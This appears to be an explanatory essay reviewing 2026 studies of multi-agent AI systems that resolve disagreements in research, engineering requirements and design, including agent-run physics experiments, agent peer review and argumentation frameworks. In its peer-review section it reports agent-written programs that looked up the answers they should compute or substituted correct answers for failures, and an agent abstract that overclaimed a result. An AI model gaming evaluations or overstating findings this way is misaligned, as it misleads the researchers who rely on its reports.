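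*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to trace which explanations of high-temperature superconductivity had support in the literature. One early favourite was that vibrations in the material bind electrons into pairs. Support later split among several competing mechanisms and differed between families of materials. An agent that judged hypotheses against the early literature would probably have marked down explanations that later gained support. The paper concludes that a consensus extracted by models cannot decide between rival theories, because how often researchers repeat or cite an idea does not measure whether it is true.

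Co-Scientist partly protects against this problem by rewarding novelty, grouping hypotheses to keep the search diverse, and giving the researcher a ranked list instead of a single answer. But the same family of models proposes, reviews and ranks the hypotheses, so its agents may share blind spots. Google DeepMind's description does not include an agent whose only job is to attack the leading hypothesis.

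*LLM-IDEA* (2026), a system for discovering how processes work, includes a contrarian agent called Diogenes. In every round, this agent must contradict at least one high-confidence hypothesis, and it can add a short explanation of why the consensus is wrong. Its instructions also require it to give probabilities that go against the apparent consensus. These probabilities are useless as estimates, because the agent would give a true hypothesis a low probability if the other agents accepted it. If four agents put a hypothesis at 90% and the contrarian put it at 10%, averaging them would lower the team's estimate to 74% even if the contrarian had found nothing wrong. A designer should therefore share the contrarian's objections but leave out its probabilities. Even the objections may do harm, since a dissenting agent made the Gemini teams in Li and colleagues' experiments much less accurate.

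Using different base models is another way to get disagreement. Torres lists a project by Chung, Du and Wesley in which agents from several model families, with no central coordinator, produced new mathematical results. One concerned how equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The project shows that a mixed team can make discoveries, but not that mixing the models led to them. Mathematics suits such teams unusually well because a proof can settle a disagreement without experiments.

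Most ideas that contradict well-tested findings are wrong, so it would be a mistake to reward a hypothesis just for being unpopular. But an unlikely hypothesis can still be the best one to test. Suppose the hot-spot explanation has a 60% chance of being right, confirming it would save the hydrogen company €1 million, and the test costs €200,000, so the expected gain is €400,000. The gas-leak explanation has only a 10% chance of being right, but confirming it would save €20 million and the test costs €500,000, so the expected gain is €1.5 million.

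A judge that ranks explanations by how well they are supported will put hot spots first, even though the company should test for gas leaks first. Agents could estimate the probability, the benefit and the cost separately, so that the researchers could see which estimate the choice depends on. Here the gas-leak test is the better choice as long as a leak has more than a 4.5% chance of being the right explanation, so the agents would not need to agree on whether the chance is 5% or 20%.

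## What happens when agents can check a disputed claim by experiment?

An experiment can settle a disagreement only if the rival claims predict different results. Suppose the hydrogen company's chemist agent blames gas leaks for membranes wearing out quickly on wind power, while the engineer agent blames hot spots. They could test this with two cells, one running steadily at low power and the other switching repeatedly between medium and high power. The first cell should wear out sooner if gas leaks are the cause, and the second if hot spots are. Running a membrane on wind power wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both agents expect it to wear out quickly.

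The agents have to agree before the test on which results would count against each claim. If they wait until after a test of two cells, for example, the losing agent could object that the cells were too cold, and the winning agent could pick whichever measurement suited it. If they take ten independent measurements, and each has a 5% chance of supporting a false claim by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. They also need to agree in advance on what would invalidate the test, such as a pump failure that dries out both cells. Otherwise each agent would look for faults only in the results it dislikes.

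### A result that agreed with the theory and didn't count

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) describe agents that followed rules like these in a physics laboratory in Japan. The laboratory studies spins, which are defects in diamond that behave like tiny magnets. Microwave pulses turn the spins, and the light they give off under a laser shows how far they have turned. Each spin responds slightly differently to a pulse, so their combined signal after several pulses is hard to predict.

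Proposer agents (GPT-5.6) suggested research questions, and a principal investigator agent (GPT-6) rejected 75 of their proposals over about 30 hours before choosing one. The chosen question was how many calibration measurements are enough to predict the signal after any sequence of up to *L* pulses, if only the phase of each pulse varies. The principal investigator proved that the answer is *L*² + 1, or ten measurements for up to three pulses. The upper limit in the proposal was 91. Another agent checked the mathematics on a supercomputer.

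The proof assumes that each spin makes the same errors throughout a sequence. Real spins might not, so the agents needed an experiment. They planned to take at least ten calibration measurements, use them to predict the signals of four other sequences (the targets), and compare the predictions with the measured signals.

The principal investigator rejected the first design because success would not have been evidence for the new law. The design included nine calibration measurements of three-pulse sequences, and interpolation, which estimates values between measured points, would have predicted the targets just as well as the law. A manager agent proposed redesigning the experiment instead of giving up. The new design used five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones. The law used all ten measurements to predict a difference between the targets, which the agents summarised in one number,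 the contrast. Two interpolation methods, which used only the five three-pulse measurements, predicted a contrast of zero.

Before taking any data, the principal investigator fixed a rule for the verdict:

| Verdict | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Support | All controls pass, and the contrast and all four targets are within set distances of the predictions, with 99% confidence for each criterion |
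| Contradiction | All controls pass, and at least one of these measurements is clearly too far from its prediction |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, including any run that fails a control |

For instance, the contrast had to be within 20% of its predicted value. The experimentalist agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, also had to record the predictions before it analysed the targets, so that it could not adjust the predictions to fit the results.

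The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls, in which shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the signal unchanged. The principal investigator therefore called the run inconclusive. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the lights. The experiment switched between two control programs every ten minutes, so measurements that should have matched were taken at different points in the drift. The agents were partly to blame, because the manager and the principal investigator had dropped an earlier plan to randomise the order in 66-second cycles.

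Switching every 30 seconds did not fix the problem in a short trial, but putting the phase shifts inside a single program did. The agents then repeated the experiment for six hours in a randomised order, with the same acceptance criteria. This time all the controls passed. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, compared with the 39.7 ± 1.3 predicted from the law.

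These agents discarded a run that had already given the answer they wanted, and they changed only how they collected the data for the next one. The second result is more convincing than if the first run had disagreed with the theory, because they weren't repeating the experiment until it gave the desired answer, which is bad practice.

The experiment was still a fairly easy test for the law to pass. No agent believed in the interpolation methods, which predict a contrast of zero whatever the calibration data, and the targets covered only sequences of three pulses. The verdict on the first run also followed automatically from the rule, so the agents showed good judgement mainly in writing the rule and keeping to it. Mansouri and colleagues did not test whether a single agent with the same rule would have done as well.

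### Ten thousand agents and a disputed saving

In the diamond laboratory, one agent had the authority to reject a result. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, which spreads this authority among competing laboratories. Research City has about ten thousand agents, including a few hundred principal investigators that propose and lead projects.

A human, called the mayor, opens a call for proposals that states a topic, a budget and a time limit. Each principal investigator in the invited labs writes either a proposal or an argument against doing the work. Three judge agents then score every proposal independently. The first assesses whether the method supports the claim, the second whether the work justifies the resources it needs, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants of computing time. In the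 first calls, the labs submitted about 150 proposals and won a few tens of grants.

In Research City, some principal investigators are sceptics, whose job is to propose repeating or refuting other labs' results. They compete for the same grants as everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. A lab's funding does not depend on whether it confirms or refutes the claim it tests. Agents in a debate often give in to a majority, and these arrangements remove some of the pressure to do so. However, Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with other ways of organising agents on the same budget.

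The mayor asked the city to improve the first stage of training language models, and the labs converged on a technique called growth. A lab using growth trains a small model and enlarges it partway through training, instead of training a large one from scratch. One lab found a small gain but could not say whether the computing power used to train the small model should count toward the total. Another found that this choice could change whether growth saved computing power.

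A third lab then won a grant to rebuild the whole experiment and include the small model's training in the grown model's total computing power. It reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested whether growth still has an advantage under this stricter accounting, and they did not all get the same answer.

Invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose a lab spends 20 units of computing power on a small model and 60 on enlarging it and finishing the training. Training an equally good model from scratch takes 100 units with ordinary settings or 75 with better ones. The result for growth then depends on what the lab counts and what it compares growth with:

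| | Ordinary training from scratch | Better training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Small model left out of the cost | 40% saving | 20% saving |
| Small model included | 20% saving | 7% extra cost |

All four results come from the same grown model. Asaria and colleagues do not say which difference caused the split. The baseline model trained from scratch seems the likelier cause, since the labs were all testing the claim that growth wins even when the small model's training is counted. The lab that reported the 30% saving had reassembled its training data, and its baseline was far from the earlier lab's. It ran each method three times, and the gap between the methods was almost a hundred times the difference between the runs from scratch. Luck in the starting values therefore can't explain the gap, but a poor baseline still could, because it can also give consistent results.

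The mayor has opened another call to settle whether growth still wins under the stricter accounting. A useful proposal would have two labs that disagree swap training data and settings. If each lab then got the other's result, the disagreement would be about the baseline, and the labs could discuss which baseline a developer would actually use.

### Reviewers who run the code

Research City's labs test one another's claims by doing new experiments. Rerunning or inspecting the original experiment takes fewer resources. In the autumn of 2026, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which spent twelve weeks doing research, mostly on small language models, and reviewing one another's work. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues published the results in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) summarises them in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

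The agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each paper. The referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the problem. If half of all drafts were broken, a referee's objection would raise the chance that a draft was broken from 50% to only 52%. The agent that edited the journal concluded that these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

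While the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions itself and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. For example, one program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own study and found that answers had leaked into the test. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

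Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. The major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. The criticisms were therefore useful suggestions for what to test, but an editor who treated every major one as fatal would have been wrong about half the time.

This weakness may come more from what the referees could see than from their being AI. A human referee who sees only the text can't discover that a program looks up its answers either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could devise.

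In the first laboratory to join, about a third of the 62 agents also corrected their own work before publishing it, posting 32 corrections in total. Other agents recomputed main findings from the saved results and reproduced every one they tested. But agents could still misinterpret accurate results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, although the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Some agents also mistook thousands of error messages from an overloaded service for a scientific finding.

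### Few new ideas

Agents can run code to show that a result is wrong, but that doesn't give them a better idea. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on it with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. By Maier's account, 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies.

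This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the conferences had already rejected many human papers and nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way. In a fairer comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 human preprints from the same months without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' work scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also describes the agents' work as more rigorous than human research but much less novel. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for repeating experiments. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters also read only the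 text, and Ahmad and colleagues found that all 21 text-only judges they tested failed a basic check using papers with scrambled words.

A comparison of published economics papers with papers by agents found a similar gap. The two groups differed mostly in their ideas and less in their execution, according to a passage from *The Economist* that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

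Sharing results may have made the shortage worse. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Research City instead lets labs work separately between periodic conferences, so they can test different approaches before learning which one is ahead.

### Right numbers, wrong conclusion

A reviewer can rerun a study successfully and still find its conclusion unjustified. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol produce five papers on environmental questions. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another developer, then reran each study from its records. It reproduced the numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four, mainly because of how the agent had interpreted its results.

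In one paper, an agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, the agent had planned to shuffle the summaries, which should have made them useless, but the shuffled summaries changed the result as much as the real ones did. Before seeing this, the agent had written a rule for when it could claim an improvement, but the draft's abstract claimed one without applying the rule. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that it had not established an improvement.

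Like the diamond laboratory, the agent set its criteria in advance and ran its controls. But the diamond laboratory had a separate agent apply the criteria before anyone drew a conclusion, whereas here that was left to the agent writing the paper. The reviewer caught the mistake because it could compare the draft with the plan. The reviewer did not check the final versions, though, so Fujimura's results do not show whether the revisions solved every problem.

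### What the finished study leaves out

A reviewer who has all the results but not the plan may miss problems that leave no trace. Waks and Glocker (2026) demonstrate this in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*. They made eight pairs of study records, one sound and one with a planted fault, and showed them one at a time to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six of the faults created a visible contradiction, such as giving one of two competing methods more training than the other, and 16 to 18 models noticed each one. The other two faults were omissions. Only one model noticed that a required measurement was missing, and only two noticed that the record did not describe how the researchers had divided their data.

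The models did not judge any faulty study to be sound. In most cases with missing items they declined to decide, as they were instructed to do when they lacked information. A simple program that had the approved plan found all eight faults, but it also had a rule written for each fault, so this does not show that such programs are better reviewers. The test is also small, and Waks and Glocker wrote the cases themselves.

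Their logical argument is stronger than the experiment. Two studies can have identical records that lack a certain measurement, even though only one study's plan required it. That study is incomplete and the other is fine, but no reviewer, however capable, can tell them apart from the records alone.

Suppose the hydrogen company's agents test 24 membranes, of which 20 last for 60,000 hours and four burst after 10,000. A report on only the 20 survivors would give an average life of 60,000 hours and contain no contradiction. The average for all 24 is about 51,700 hours. A reviewer has to know that the agents planned to test 24 to notice the omission.

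Waks and Glocker therefore propose a *study contract*, which a person approves before the work begins. It lists the question, the data, the comparisons, the planned runs, the evidence that each claim will need and the changes the agents may make along the way. Such a contract would have allowed the agents in the diamond laboratory to reorder their measurements but not to loosen their criteria. It can establish that the agents did the study they said they would, but not that their conclusion is true.

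### Slow tests and shared faults

Most scientific experiments take longer than rerunning a program. Automated laboratories could speed some up, but as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out, they are expensive, suit only some fields and cannot make cells grow faster. The diamond experiment could be repeated in six hours because its measurements take millionths of a second. Testing whether a membrane lasts 48,000 hours would take five and a half years of continuous running.

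The hydrogen company would have to use a faster, less informative test. Suppose that a three-month test at high temperature damages 80% of the membranes that would fail early on wind power, but also 30% of those that would not. If the test damages a membrane, the odds that it would fail early are multiplied by 8/3. An engineer agent that had put the chance of early failure at 90% should then raise it to 96%, and a chemist agent that had put it at 20% should raise it to 40%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence and would still disagree. If they agreed on the 80% and 30% beforehand, they can at least see that the remaining disagreement comes from what they believed before the test.

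An error in the test itself is more serious, because it affects every agent that relies on the test. In another of Fujimura's papers, about the variety of crops on Swiss farms, a critic agent had warned against using the same map both to adjust the estimates and to check them. The study switched to the farmers' own declarations, but then used those both as the true values and as the results of simulated inspections, so any mistake in them would have gone unnoticed. In Research City, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. Anyone who treated these as two separate findings would have counted the same evidence twice.

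A separate reviewer does not necessarily help. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein-design team that assigned one agent to review the others' work. The reviewer caught some problems, but it shared assumptions with the agents it was checking.

Repeating a test does not help much if the test itself may be faulty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a sensor is broken in a way that makes every claim pass. A false claim then has at least a 10% chance of passing every time, however many times the agents repeat the test with that sensor. If the agents start out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, tests with that sensor alone can make them at most about 91% sure that it is true. They can become about 99% sure if the claim also passes repeated tests with a second sensor that has the same risk of being broken, but for unrelated reasons.

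## How do engineering agents settle conflicting requirements?

Two engineers can agree on every test result and still want different designs. A thicker wall makes an aircraft stiffer, but it also adds weight and leaves less room for cables, so a structures engineer and a cabling engineer may disagree about it even though neither has made a mistake. Détienne points out in *Collaborative design*, a review of research on design teams, that design solutions are more or less acceptable rather than correct or incorrect, and one may be better by one criterion and worse by another.

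Martin, Détienne and Lavigne, in *Negotiation in collaborative assessment of design solutions*, studied how people handle such conflicts. They recorded seven meetings at Airbus in which specialists working on the centre section of a new aircraft tried to fit their designs together. Usually one group proposed a solution and another rejected it, and their arguments then tended to follow the same steps. They first checked the proposal against their constraints, such as weight. If that didn't settle it, they compared the proposal with alternatives or with a past design that had worked. If they still disagreed, somebody appealed to authority, for example by citing a respected expert, which generally ended the argument.

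One meeting ended without agreement because the specialists disagreed about the past design, so someone had to check the facts afterwards. Martin and colleagues also found that specialists could use the same word for different constraints. "Cost" meant production cost to one group and design cost to another. Détienne reports that when the search for alternatives stalled, the specialists sometimes made progress by negotiating over the constraints themselves.

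### 500 milliseconds or 30

A self-driving car combines data from its cameras, radar and other sensors into a single picture of the road, a step called sensor fusion. Suppose a safety agent allows 500 milliseconds (ms) for this step so the car can verify the data through two separate channels. An efficiency agent requires the step to finish within 30 ms, because the car plans its path ten times a second and needs the picture early in each 100 ms cycle. At 108 km/h, the car travels 15 metres in 500 ms and 0.9 metres in 30 ms.

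The two limits don't contradict each other, because a car that finishes in 30 ms meets both. The conflict arises because the safety agent set its limit to allow for a thorough check, which may need the full 500 ms. A compromise of 265 ms would be too slow for the planner and too short for the check.

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this example in *QUARE* to demonstrate a system for writing software requirements. Its five agents specialise in safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, and legal and social responsibility. All five run on GPT-4o mini, so they differ only in their instructions. Each agent reads a description of the project and writes its own list of requirements.

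QUARE then looks for conflicts in two steps. A small language model converts each requirement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program measures how similar the lists are. If two requirements score above 0.85, GPT-4o mini labels them as redundant, as competing for a limited resource, or as logically incompatible. The two sensor-fusion requirements scored 0.91, and GPT-4o mini labelled them as competing for a resource, in this case time.

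The first step detects similarity rather than conflict, so it can miss conflicts between dissimilar requirements. For example, a rule about battery life and a rule about cameras at night might compete for the same power but be too different for the program to flag.

The agents have up to three rounds to negotiate each conflict. Here the efficiency agent objected that 500 ms would use up five whole planning cycles. The safety agent then offered a fast path that would finish within 30 ms in 95% of cases, and a thorough path for anomalies. The efficiency agent asked for 99%, and insisted that the planner should never have to wait for the thorough path. In the third round they agreed on a design with three parts:

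- The fast path combines the data within 30 ms in at least 99% of cases.
- The thorough path takes up to 500 ms when something looks abnormal, and runs in the background.
- The planner uses the fast path's result until the thorough path finishes.

This is much better than 265 ms, but Cheng and colleagues go too far when they say that it sacrifices neither safety nor efficiency. When something looks abnormal, the car now drives on unverified data for up to half a second. Whether that is safe depends on how often the fast path is wrong in those cases, and the agents had no test results on this. They also didn't check whether anyone can build a fast path that meets the 99% target.

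The safety agent made all the revisions, and neither agent asked whether the 30 ms limit could be raised to 40 ms. That limit comes from a specification for Apollo, an open-source driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. People wrote the specification and could change it, much as the Airbus specialists renegotiated their constraints.

### Three-quarters of the conflicts stay open

Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five projects, including the self-driving car, a cash machine and a library system. They compared it with their own reconstructions of two earlier multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev. QUARE resolved 25.0% of the conflicts it detected, while MARE resolved 66.7% and iReDev 46.7%.

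However, QUARE detected 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. For every 100 conflicts MARE found, it resolved about 67 and left 33 open, while QUARE found 320, resolved 80 and left 240 open. Cheng and colleagues argue that engineers are better off knowing about more conflicts, even if people have to settle many of them. This is reasonable if the extra conflicts are real, but they don't report how many were.

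If the agents haven't agreed after three rounds, QUARE records the conflict for people to review and passes it to a later step, which merges all the requirements using a priority weight for each agent's concern. The weights are equal by default, so a car's safety counts for no more than its energy use. Few engineers would accept that, so setting the weights is one of the most important decisions in the process.

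QUARE's most impressive result is its compliance coverage, the share of relevant clauses in a published standard, such as ISO 26262 for car safety, that the requirements satisfy at least partly, as judged by a language model. QUARE reached 98.2%, while MARE and iReDev both scored just under 48%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to QUARE's verification step, which looks up the clauses and compares the requirements with them. MARE and iReDev have no such step, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of negotiation.

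Human ratings suggest a smaller advantage for QUARE. Two people rated 74 requirements on a five-point scale without knowing which system had written them. They gave QUARE 4.30 for feasibility and MARE and iReDev 4.27 each, whereas a model judge had given QUARE 4.97 and the others 3.73. The human ratings differed more on how easily an engineer could verify the requirements, with QUARE at 4.27, MARE at 4.00 and iReDev at 4.05.

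### Arguments that attack one another

Priority weights can produce a decision, but they don't explain it to an engineer or a safety inspector. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published by the same group a month after QUARE, is meant to provide that explanation. It keeps most of QUARE but uses formal argumentation to decide which requirements remain after the negotiation.

ArgRE uses a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. The framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Once the attacks are listed, the content of the arguments is no longer used. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member. A set *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*.

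ArgRE offers two of the several ways to choose which arguments to accept. To find the *grounded extension*, a program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, adds the arguments that these defend, and continues until there is nothing left to add. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.

If C attacks B and B attacks A, both methods accept C and A, because C defends A. If A and B attack each other and no other arguments are involved, the grounded extension is empty, because neither argument is safe from attack, but there are two preferred extensions, one containing A and the other B. The two methods can differ only when the attacks form a loop like this one.

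ArgRE turns the record of a negotiation into arguments and adds attacks by three rules. A critique attacks the proposal it objects to. A refinement, which is a revised proposal, attacks the version it replaces, and it also attacks the critique it answers. The sensor-fusion negotiation then looks like this:

| | Agent | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Safety | Allow 500 ms | None |
| a2 | Efficiency | Too slow, require 30 ms | a1 |
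| a3 | Safety | Fast path in 95% of cases, plus a thorough path | a1, a2 |
| a4 | Efficiency | Require 99% and no waiting | a3 |
| a5 | Safety | Final three-part design | a3, a4 |
| a6 | Efficiency | Accept the final design | a2 |

Nothing attacks a5 or a6, so ArgRE accepts them. They attack a2, a3 and a4, so ArgRE rejects those three. Both of a1's attackers are among them, so a1 becomes acceptable again. ArgRE therefore accepts a1, a5 and a6, and the original 500 ms proposal comes back even though the safety agent replaced it twice.

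Cheng and colleagues explain that a1 represents the original intention behind the final design, and a later step merges the two. Their diagram of the example leaves a1 out of the accepted set, but it belongs there under Dung's definitions.

Oddly, a1 returns because the efficiency agent accepts the compromise, even though that agent had objected to a1. Its acceptance (a6) attacks its original objection (a2), which would otherwise survive and keep a1 out. This attack doesn't follow from the three rules, but comes from a language model's judgement that accepting the final design cancels the original objection. A simple fix would be to have each refinement attack every earlier version, so that a5 also attacks a1.

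### Does the formalism decide the conflict?

In this example, ArgRE mostly records a decision the agents have already made. The last refinement attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers, and nothing attacks the refinement, so ArgRE will always accept it, whether or not the design is good. Suppose the safety agent had ended by repeating its 500 ms limit and promising to speed things up later. ArgRE would have accepted that too if the model that reads the record had labelled it as a refinement that answered the critique and the efficiency agent had stopped objecting.

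The formalism has more influence when nobody answers a critique, because ArgRE then rejects the proposal however weak the critique is. A single objection from one agent can therefore remove a requirement. This seems to have happened often. In the tests, about 85% of attacks were critiques of proposals and only about 6% were refinements answering critiques, so either the agents left most objections unanswered or the model failed to extract their answers, which would have the same effect.

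This stricter rule reduced compliance coverage to 84.7%, compared with 98.2% for both QUARE and a version of ArgRE without the formal argumentation. Rejected requirements no longer count, so any clause that only they satisfied is left uncovered. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to refinements that later ones replaced. For example, if a3 satisfied a clause that its replacement, a5, did not, that clause would be left uncovered. But unanswered critiques may matter at least as much, since only about 9% of attacks came from a refinement replacing an earlier version.

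Lower coverage isn't necessarily worse, because QUARE can cover a clause with a requirement that another agent had good reason to oppose. But an uncovered safety clause could mean that ArgRE dropped something the car needs, so an engineer should check each one.

The choice between grounded and preferred extensions made no difference in the standard tests, because agents negotiated in pairs and their attacks never formed loops. To create loops, Cheng and colleagues added a round in which agents from different negotiations criticised each other's accepted proposals. In the driving project, the fast path then conflicted with the sustainability agent's limit on power. With the grounded extension, ArgRE rejected both and flagged the gap for a person to review. With preferred extensions, it could keep either one. Its priorities put safety first, then efficiency, then sustainability, so it kept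 the fast path and deferred the power limit. Across the five projects, coverage was 78.3% with the grounded extension and 86.2% with preferred extensions.

The priorities that decided that conflict came from people. ArgRE's method of applying them also has a flaw. It adds up the weights of the arguments in each preferred extension and picks the highest total, so an extension can be chosen simply because it contains more arguments. If every argument has a weight of 0.2, three trivial ones outweigh two important ones by 0.6 to 0.4.

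ArgRE's main benefit is the record it leaves. Three raters scored, from 1 to 5, how explicitly the material they saw justified each of 21 requirements. ArgRE averaged 4.32, and the version without formal argumentation averaged 3.07. The comparison was unfair because the raters saw an argument graph and cards that traced each decision for ArgRE, but only a list of requirements for the other version. A bare list contains few reasons, so ArgRE was almost certain to score higher. A written summary of the negotiation would have been a better comparison. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

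The record was also often incomplete. On average, ArgRE could trace 40.9% of the accepted requirements all the way back to an original proposal, but in the driving project it could trace only 19.0%.

Even so, an automatic record could be valuable. Researchers have long tried to get designers to write down the reasons for their choices, but Détienne notes that designers tend to avoid this because it takes effort and brings no immediate benefit. ArgRE records these reasons automatically, which adds about 85 seconds to each run. If an engineer thinks an attack is unjustified, they can delete it and see the new result in less than a second.

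### Trade-offs on a Pareto front

Engineers often handle trade-offs by optimising instead of arguing. Suppose they have measured four ways to build single-path sensor fusion. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Delay | Faults missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 ms | 40 |
| B | 80 ms | 15 |
| C | 120 ms | 20 |
| D | 500 ms | 2 |

C is never the best choice, because B is faster and misses fewer faults. Among the other three designs, a faster one always misses more faults. These three form the *Pareto front*, the set of designs for which no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

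The front also shows how much delay each improvement adds. Moving from A to B adds 50 ms and catches 25 more faults, or 2 ms per fault. Moving from B to D adds 420 ms and catches 13 more, or about 32 ms per fault. A is the best choice if catching one more fault per 10,000 is worth less than 2 ms of delay, D is best if it is worth more than about 32 ms, and B is best for anything in between. The safety and efficiency agents can therefore have a disagreement of value, in which they accept every number in the table but prefer different designs.

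A program can pick a design only if somebody gives it a rule for weighing the objectives. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared AI agents for software development by their accuracy, energy use and speed. Several set-ups were usually on the Pareto front, so the study picked one with a score that gave the three objectives equal weight, which is as much a choice as any other weighting, even if it may look neutral.

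Cheng and colleagues prefer argumentation to optimisation because a Pareto front doesn't record why a team chose one design over another. Argument can also produce a design that wasn't in the table. The two-path design delays the planner by 30 ms, like A, and could eventually catch about as many faults as D, though up to half a second late. The agents found it by separating the time until the planner can act from the time until the car has verified the data, which the original requirement had treated as one delay. An optimiser that could only adjust the length of a single path would not have found this design.

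Once the agents have the idea, an optimiser is better at setting the details, such as how abnormal the data should look before the thorough path starts. In *Agentic Optimization* (2026), agents help with this step by choosing and configuring the algorithm that searches for a design, but they never propose a design themselves. Each agent did better overall than at least three of the four standard methods in the comparison.

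### Simulators in place of argument

To draw a Pareto front, engineers need to know how each design would perform, which simulators can often predict. Jin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Aerodynamics-Aware Automotive Styling Design*, apply this to the conflict between a car's looks and its air resistance. A full airflow simulation can take hours or days, but one agent in their system uses a model trained on 8,000 simulated cars to estimate air resistance in about two seconds. A styling agent and an aerodynamics agent could check that estimate instead of arguing about whether a new roofline increases air resistance.

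The estimates closely matched full simulations for cars from the same collection. But for a new design, the system has to reconstruct the car's three-dimensional shape from a picture, and it did this poorly. The reconstructed shapes scored 0.20 for overlap with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, so even accurate estimates for them wouldn't settle a conflict about the actual design. The system also has no simulator for beauty, so Jin and colleagues asked ten professional car designers to rank the sketches.

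Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, divide the work between four agents. A designer proposes a concept, a modeller builds a 3D model of it, a verifier simulates it and an optimiser adjusts its dimensions. One task was to design a machine-tool column, which has to be stiff but not too heavy. Its mass was limited to 1.70 tonnes and its deformation under a specified load to 25 micrometres. The first design deformed by 30.79 micrometres in simulation, so it had clearly failed, and the optimiser could start changing it without discussion. Another task was to design a gas-turbine blade that weighed less than 10.80 kilograms and kept its average surface temperature below 840 kelvin.

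People still had to help with the simulations. The agents automated about 82% of the simulation work for the column and 70% for the blade, but they had trouble identifying the surfaces on which forces or heat act. If an agent applies the load to the wrong surface, the simulator will still produce precise results, but for a different problem from the intended one.

Simulators are also useful for comparing how well AI models do engineering. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 101 design tasks, most of which have no single right answer. For instance, there are infinitely many ways to control the temperature of a stirred tank, so a program runs each design and scores it out of 100 based on how well it meets the requirements. But people decided how many points each requirement is worth.

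People also set the limits a design has to meet. If the machine-tool company raised its limit from 25 to 31 micrometres, the column that failed would pass. Whether the company should raise it depends on how precise its customers need the machine to be and what they will pay for that precision. The car's maker and its regulators have to decide whether half a second of driving on unverified data is acceptable. Agents with a simulator can make these decisions easier by working out what would change under a different limit, such as how much lighter the column could be at 31 micrometres, or how many more faults the car would catch if its planner could wait 40 ms instead of 30.

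## How do agents handle disagreement in economics and finance?

An engineering team can simulate how much a thinner column would bend, but a central bank that raises its interest rate has to wait a year or more for most of the effect on prices and jobs. It never finds out what would have happened at a different rate, and the outcome may not settle an argument, because other things will have changed in the meantime. Economists also use different models of the economy, so two of them can expect different results from the same figures. And the choice of a rate depends partly on values, because it trades inflation against unemployment.

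### One forecast, two interest rates

Suppose two agents advise a central bank whose interest rate is 4%. One is a hawk, which in central banking means someone who worries more about inflation, and the other is a dove, who worries more about unemployment. With invented numbers, both expect that at the current rate inflation will be 3% next year, one point above the bank's target, and unemployment will be 4%, which both consider ideal. They also agree that each point added to the interest rate would lower inflation by half a point and raise unemployment by half a point. Each agent wants to minimise

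*w* × (inflation − 2)² + (1 − *w*) × (unemployment − 4)²,

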